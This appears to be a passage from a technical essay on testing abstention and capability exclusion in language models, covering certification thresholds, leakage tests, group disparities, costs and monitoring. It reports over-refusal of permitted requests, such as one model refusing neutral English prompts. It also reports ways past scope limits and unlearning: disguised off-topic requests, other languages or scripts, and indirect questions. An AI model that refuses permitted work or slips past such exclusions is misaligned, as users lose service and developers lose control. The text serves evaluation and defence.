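*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, October 2026) tests "certified abstention" on language models that choose from a fixed list of options, such as possible topics for a customer's message. The system predicts how likely each choice is to be wrong from signs such as the gap between the two most probable options. It then tests thresholds for answering, from strict to permissive, using the same kind of upper bound as Geifman and El-Yaniv, and keeps the last one that passes before the first failure.

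The certificate applies to conditions for which the developer already has labelled data, and only if future cases come from those same conditions. For new conditions, SHIFT-JEV uses the strictest threshold it has certified so far. Saeed and colleagues state that "no such guarantee is possible for unseen shifts" and instead report how often the system missed its target.

The tests covered two small Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 4 billion weights, under nine kinds of change, including new subjects, reworded options and different proportions of correct answers. Training and testing each model three times gave 27 tests per model.

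| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage with a 5% target | 0% | 1.4% |
| Tests above the 5% target | 0 of 27 | 0 of 27 |
| Coverage with a 10% target | 33.3% | 60.1% |
| Average selective risk with a 10% target | 5.2% | 6.2% |
| Tests above the 10% target | 4 of 27 | 6 of 27 |

The perfect record at 5% is worthless, as Saeed and colleagues acknowledge, because the system declined almost everything. It had too few labelled cases to certify a more useful threshold. Certifying with 90% confidence that the error rate is at most 5% takes 45 answered cases if none is wrong and 77 if one is.

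With a target of 10%, SHIFT-JEV was useful but sometimes exceeded the target. A threshold on the model's highest option probability did much worse with the smaller model, exceeding the target in 15 of 27 tests. With the larger model, it exceeded the target in five tests, compared with six for SHIFT-JEV. Using the strictest certified threshold for every case reduced SHIFT-JEV's failures to three tests with the smaller model and two with the larger, but Saeed and colleagues found this rule only after seeing the results.

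No threshold can help much when a model is confidently wrong. Even among the 5% of choices the smaller model was most confident about, 30% to 60% were wrong when it sorted bank customers' questions into 77 topics and financial tweets into 20. A separate test removed the correct option from each list, so that every answer was wrong. SHIFT-JEV declined only about 40% of these questions with either model.

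Some changes in the data don't affect a model's confidence. When one news topic became much more common, detectors based on confidence or on how unfamiliar the text looked detected the change in at most 1% of trials. Counting how often the model predicted each topic revealed the change in 95% of trials with the smaller model and 99% with the larger one, after about 36 messages. This check needs no labels, but it raised false alarms in 6% to 10% of trials without a change.

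When labelled data from the new conditions arrive, the developer can retrain the model and certify a new threshold. Saeed and colleagues did this with 160 held-out financial tweets and a 10% target. The smaller model then answered only five of 400 test tweets and got two wrong, while the larger one answered 22 of 300 and got six wrong. With so few answers, chance may explain part of the excess over the target. A developer would need many more labelled tweets for a useful certificate, and the topics could change again before the labelling was finished.

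## Testing a removed capability and testing learned abstention

Developers who exclude a task need to check that the system no longer performs it, while those who rely on learned abstention need to check that the system is right when it does answer.

An exclusion test uses one set of requests from the excluded class and another set of permitted requests, including some that resemble the excluded ones. Leakage is the share of excluded requests that the system answers. Over-refusal is the number of permitted requests that the system refuses but would answer correctly with the exclusion turned off.

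### Looking for leaks

In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind on 20 open models. They used system prompts to turn each model into 21 single-purpose assistants, such as a medical scheduler. Every assistant received 50 questions about its own subject and 3,351 exam questions about other subjects. Another model then disguised the exam questions as requests the assistant should accept, without changing the underlying questions. The table shows the English results for four of the larger models.

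| Model | Permitted questions refused | Plain off-topic questions answered | Disguised off-topic questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 1% | 1% | 71% |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 1% | 20% | 64% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | Under 1% | 30% | 96% |
| Mistral (24B) | 27% | Under 1% | 24% |

A test with only plain questions would have made Qwen-3's exclusion look almost perfect. Mistral leaked least on disguised questions, but it refused more than a quarter of the questions it was supposed to answer. Patients rarely hide a physics problem in a request for an appointment, so the last column matters mainly where people have a reason to get around the limit. A tester should report results for plain and disguised requests separately, because their average depends on how many of each the test contains.

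Removed knowledge can also leak when the language changes, even if nobody is trying to extract it. Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, taught models a set of facts, used unlearning to remove them in one language, and then tested the models in 174 combinations of language and script. One common unlearning method removed the facts almost completely in the original language but achieved 90% removal in only 18% of the others. In one example, a model was trained to unlearn a fact using Hindi questions written in Latin letters. The probability of the right answer fell from 0.54 to below 0.001 when the question was in Latin letters, but only from 0.98 to 0.96 when the same question was in Hindi script.

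In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), unlearning in English cut a model's score on English questions from 97 to about 4 but left its score on Chinese questions at about 88. The evidence on paraphrases is less consistent. Skow and colleagues found that some wordings recovered much more of the removed knowledge than others, while *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) reports that rewording a question rarely recovered it.

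Permitted requests need the same variety. According to *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts in English and none in Swahili. In *Mizan* (2026), a test of Iraqi Arabic, one model refused 6 of 50 questions in the Iraqi dialect but none in standard Arabic. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that a model could look well balanced on one over-refusal benchmark and refuse far too much on another. So developers should draw permitted requests from the system's actual use where possible.

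Multi-step questions can reveal knowledge that a direct question does not. If a developer removes the fact that Louis Joseph was a French citizen, a tester can ask which continent his country of citizenship is on. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six kinds of indirect question. With one unlearning method, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell by 72% on direct questions but only 27% on questions that required reasoning backwards from a false consequence. With some other methods, direct questions revealed more of the removed knowledge than several of the indirect kinds did, so a test needs both direct and indirect questions.

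### When a test finds no leaks

Suppose that a tester sends n randomly chosen excluded requests and the system refuses them all. If the true leakage rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p for which that chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, no leaks in 3,000 requests gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 0.1% on the leak rate. A single leak would raise the bound to about 0.16%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reporting new operations with no complications.

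A bound of 0.1% still allows 100 leaks a day if users send 100,000 excluded requests daily. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by estimating how likely each test request is to produce the unwanted behaviour. It then uses the highest of these probabilities to forecast failures across up to 1,000 times as many requests as were tested.

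The bound applies only to requests like those in the test. A tester who tried only the two phrases Google blocked in its liver block would have found no leaks, although reworded searches got through. The bound is also higher for a smaller group of requests within the test. If only 100 of the 3,000 requests are in Swahili, the upper bound for Swahili is about 3%.

Repeating requests does not solve this, because 600 requests tried five times each are not 3,000 independent requests. Repetition does help find which requests can leak. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B on 5,694 prompts intended to produce unsafe answers. Of the 4,923 that produced none in five tries, 790 produced at least one in a separate run of 150 tries. Across all prompts, about 7.5% of answers were unsafe in both runs. Testers should therefore spend most of their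 effort on new requests when estimating that share, but try each request many times when looking for individual weaknesses to repair.

### Measuring abstention across thresholds

To test learned abstention, the tester has the system answer every question and ranks the answers by confidence. The tester then releases answers from the top of the list down, measuring coverage and selective risk at each point. Plotting these measurements gives the risk-coverage curve. The two invented systems below both get 80% of questions right when they answer everything.

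| Coverage | Selective risk, system A | Selective risk, system B | Selective risk, perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 5% | 0% |
| 40% | 3% | 6% | 0% |
| 60% | 5% | 7% | 0% |
| 80% | 12% | 10% | 0% |
| 100% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

System A is safer at 60% coverage and system B at 80%, so neither is better for every use. A fair comparison tests systems at the same coverage, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. Wen and colleagues list a measure that averages the risk over all thresholds, but this includes thresholds that the developer would never use. The distance from the last column shows how much a system could improve, though better confidence scores can't always produce that improvement. Rabanser traces this distance to five sources, including poor ranking, noise in the data and the limits of the model itself.

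The test questions should come from topics or sites that the developer kept out of training. If the developer splits questions at random, near-copies of the training questions end up in the test, and the confidence estimator looks better than it is, as the results of Yax and colleagues suggest. A stricter procedure is to leave out one topic or site at a time, train the estimator and set the threshold on the rest, and test on the part left out. The developer should report the result for each topic or site separately, because an average can hide a failure on one of them.

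*XDecideBench* (2026) tested abstention across languages. With thresholds meant to keep errors at 5% in English, six models had error rates of 7.8% to 12.4% in German and French on a test of logical relations between sentences. On requests to a voice assistant, the same procedure mostly kept errors near the target, but coverage fell, with one model answering 46.8% of the English requests and only 10.8% of the Swahili ones.

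A developer should also vary the question format. According to *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), just adding an extra answer option can cause models to decline problems they can solve.

### Differences between groups

Abstention can improve average accuracy while leaving some groups of people further behind. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found this on five datasets of images and text. In one language task, letting the model abstain on half of all cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the second worst. In a task of recognizing hair colour in photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell as the model abstained more often.

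The cause was confident errors. A model that looks for fluid around the lungs in X-rays can learn to rely on chest tubes, which doctors use to treat the condition. It may then confidently clear patients who have fluid but no tube, including undiagnosed patients. Raising the confidence threshold does not remove these errors. When Jones and colleagues trained models to be about equally accurate across groups before abstaining, abstention improved accuracy in every group.

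Abstention can also reduce coverage more for some groups than for others. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sent 1,000 requests in each of 51 languages to three commercial classifiers and referred any answer with less than 90% confidence to a person. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna handled 59% of the English requests automatically, compared with 36% in Swahili and 27% in Javanese. Even when a classifier got a request right in both English and another language, the English version met the threshold 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points more often on average. The answers that met the threshold were rarely wrong in any language, so an audit of errors alone would have missed most of the problem. Translating the requests into English first reduced the gap to between 0.8 and 1.4 points.

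A separate threshold for each language doesn't remove the difference if the confidence scores rank answers poorly. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) tested seven open models on exam questions in 16 African languages. On average, the models could answer only 7.6% of these questions while keeping their error rates as low as in English. Recalibration made the stated confidence much more accurate but left that share unchanged. If the scores had ranked the same answers perfectly, the models could have answered 50.8%, so low accuracy and poor ranking each accounted for about half of the shortfall.

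Unequal coverage is not always unfair. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) tested models that predict whether a pupil will answer a maths question correctly. The models declined 19% to 22% of cases in each gender group. They declined 22% to 29% of cases for older pupils and 15% to 18% for younger ones, probably because the older pupils' questions were harder.

A developer can make coverage more equal across groups just by adding random noise to the confidence scores, but this causes more errors. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, therefore compared a more even-handed confidence score with a deliberately noisy one. On pictures of birds, the even-handed score greatly reduced the coverage gap and did better than noise. On a second image collection, it raised the error rate in the worst group by 5.4 to 6.6 points, and with one of the three models it did no better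 than noise. A report should therefore include both coverage and selective risk for each group.

### Comparing the costs

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 9 and declining earns 0. The system gets 80% of requests right if it answers everything.

| Policy | Calculation | Points per request |
|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 0.80 − 0.20 × 9 | −1.00 |
| Exclude the task | 0 | 0 |
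| Exclude the task, with 5% leakage | 0.05 × (−1.00) | −0.05 |
| Abstain, with 60% coverage and 5% risk | 0.60 × (0.95 − 0.05 × 9) | +0.30 |
| Abstain, with 60% coverage and 15% risk | 0.60 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 9) | −0.30 |

Abstention is the best policy if the selective risk stays at 5%, but it is worse than even the leaky exclusion if distribution shift raises that risk to 15%. By Chow's rule, the break-even risk is 10%. Higher coverage increases the size of the gain or loss but doesn't change whether it is a gain or a loss. If the risk alternated between 5% and 15%, abstention would beat a perfect exclusion as long as the risk was 15% less than half the time.

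The exclusion withholds more right answers than the abstaining system does. At 5% risk, the abstaining system releases 57 right answers and 3 wrong ones per 100 requests, and withholds 23 right and 17 wrong. The exclusion withholds all 80 right answers.

The figure for the loss from leakage depends on the assumption that leaked requests are no harder than the others. If the system got only 60% of them right, the loss would triple to 0.15 points per request. An average can also hide a group that abstention harms. If 90% of the released answers are in English with a 4% error rate, and 10% are in Swahili with a 14% error rate, the overall error rate is still 5%. But each Swahili answer loses 0.40 points on average, so Swahili speakers would be better off with the exclusion.

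A test needs enough cases to show that the risk is below break-even. An observed error rate of 5% rules out a true rate of 10% with 95% confidence if it comes from 200 released answers, but not if it comes from 100. The developer needs about 200 released answers for every topic or group that the claim covers.

### Monitoring after release

Reviewers have to look for leaks in an exclusion among the requests the system answered, where leaks may be rare. The imaginary mushroom filter from earlier let through 500 requests in a million. A random sample of 1,000 answered requests would have only about a 40% chance of containing one of them. A second, more sensitive filter can select suspicious requests for review, but reviewers should also check some at random, in case both filters miss the same ones.

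Over-refusal produces more visible signs. Refusals may become more common in one language, or users may get an answer after rewording a harmless request. A monitor that searches only for phrases such as "I can't help with that" can still miss some refusals, such as those in the Iraqi test, which were empty replies.

For an abstaining system, a fall in coverage can reveal a shift before anyone has checked the answers. Developers should track coverage by group, along with how often the system gives each kind of answer, which can change even when confidence doesn't. Rabanser shows that a system's owner could also deliberately make it falsely uncertain about a chosen group, denying those people service while overall accuracy remained high. Calibration audits can help detect this if the auditor can verify that the company runs the same model it submitted for testing.

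Confident errors are the hardest failure to detect. The system gives them without warning, and users who needed to ask often can't tell that the answer is wrong. Staff who handle only declined cases will never see them, so in the cost example they would miss all three wrong answers per 100 requests.

Developers therefore have to check a random sample of released answers against an independent source. Suppose they check 100 answers a week and investigate whenever ten or more are wrong. If the true error rate is 5%, they will have a false alarm in about 3% of weeks. If the rate has risen to 15%, they will detect the rise in about 94% of weeks. To detect a shift that affects only one group, they would need a sample from that group.

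### When to restore an excluded capability

Users can't see whether a blocked capability has improved, but the developer can privately test each new model on the excluded requests and have experts grade the answers. The test is worth repeating after every major update, since Yang and colleagues found that training can change which problems a model can solve.

The case for restoring the capability is strong when the upper bound on selective risk is below break-even for every important topic and group. If a wrong answer loses L points, the break-even risk is 1/(1 + L). By the rule of three, an error-free test needs about 3 × (1 + L) released answers to bring the upper bound down to that level.

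| Cost of a wrong answer | Break-even risk | Answers needed, with no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% | About 30 |
| 99 | 1% | About 300 |
| 999 | 0.1% | About 3,000 |
| 999,999 | 0.0001% | About 3 million |

A developer can run the first three tests in a few weeks. The last test may be impractical, as with Google's gorilla label. In that case, an exclusion is reasonable even if the model has improved greatly, particularly when users have a good substitute.

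The developer should publish in advance the error rate required to lift the exclusion, which Google did not do for the gorilla label. Without that figure, the developer can keep postponing the decision or lift the exclusion because of commercial pressure.

The requests blocked while a capability is removed may not resemble those that arrive once the developer restores it, because people who know that an app can't identify mushrooms rarely ask it to. The developer can limit the damage by restoring the capability first for a small share of users, and only for the topics and languages that passed the test. If the weekly checks then show a selective risk above break-even, the developer can reinstate the exclusion for only the affected topic or language.
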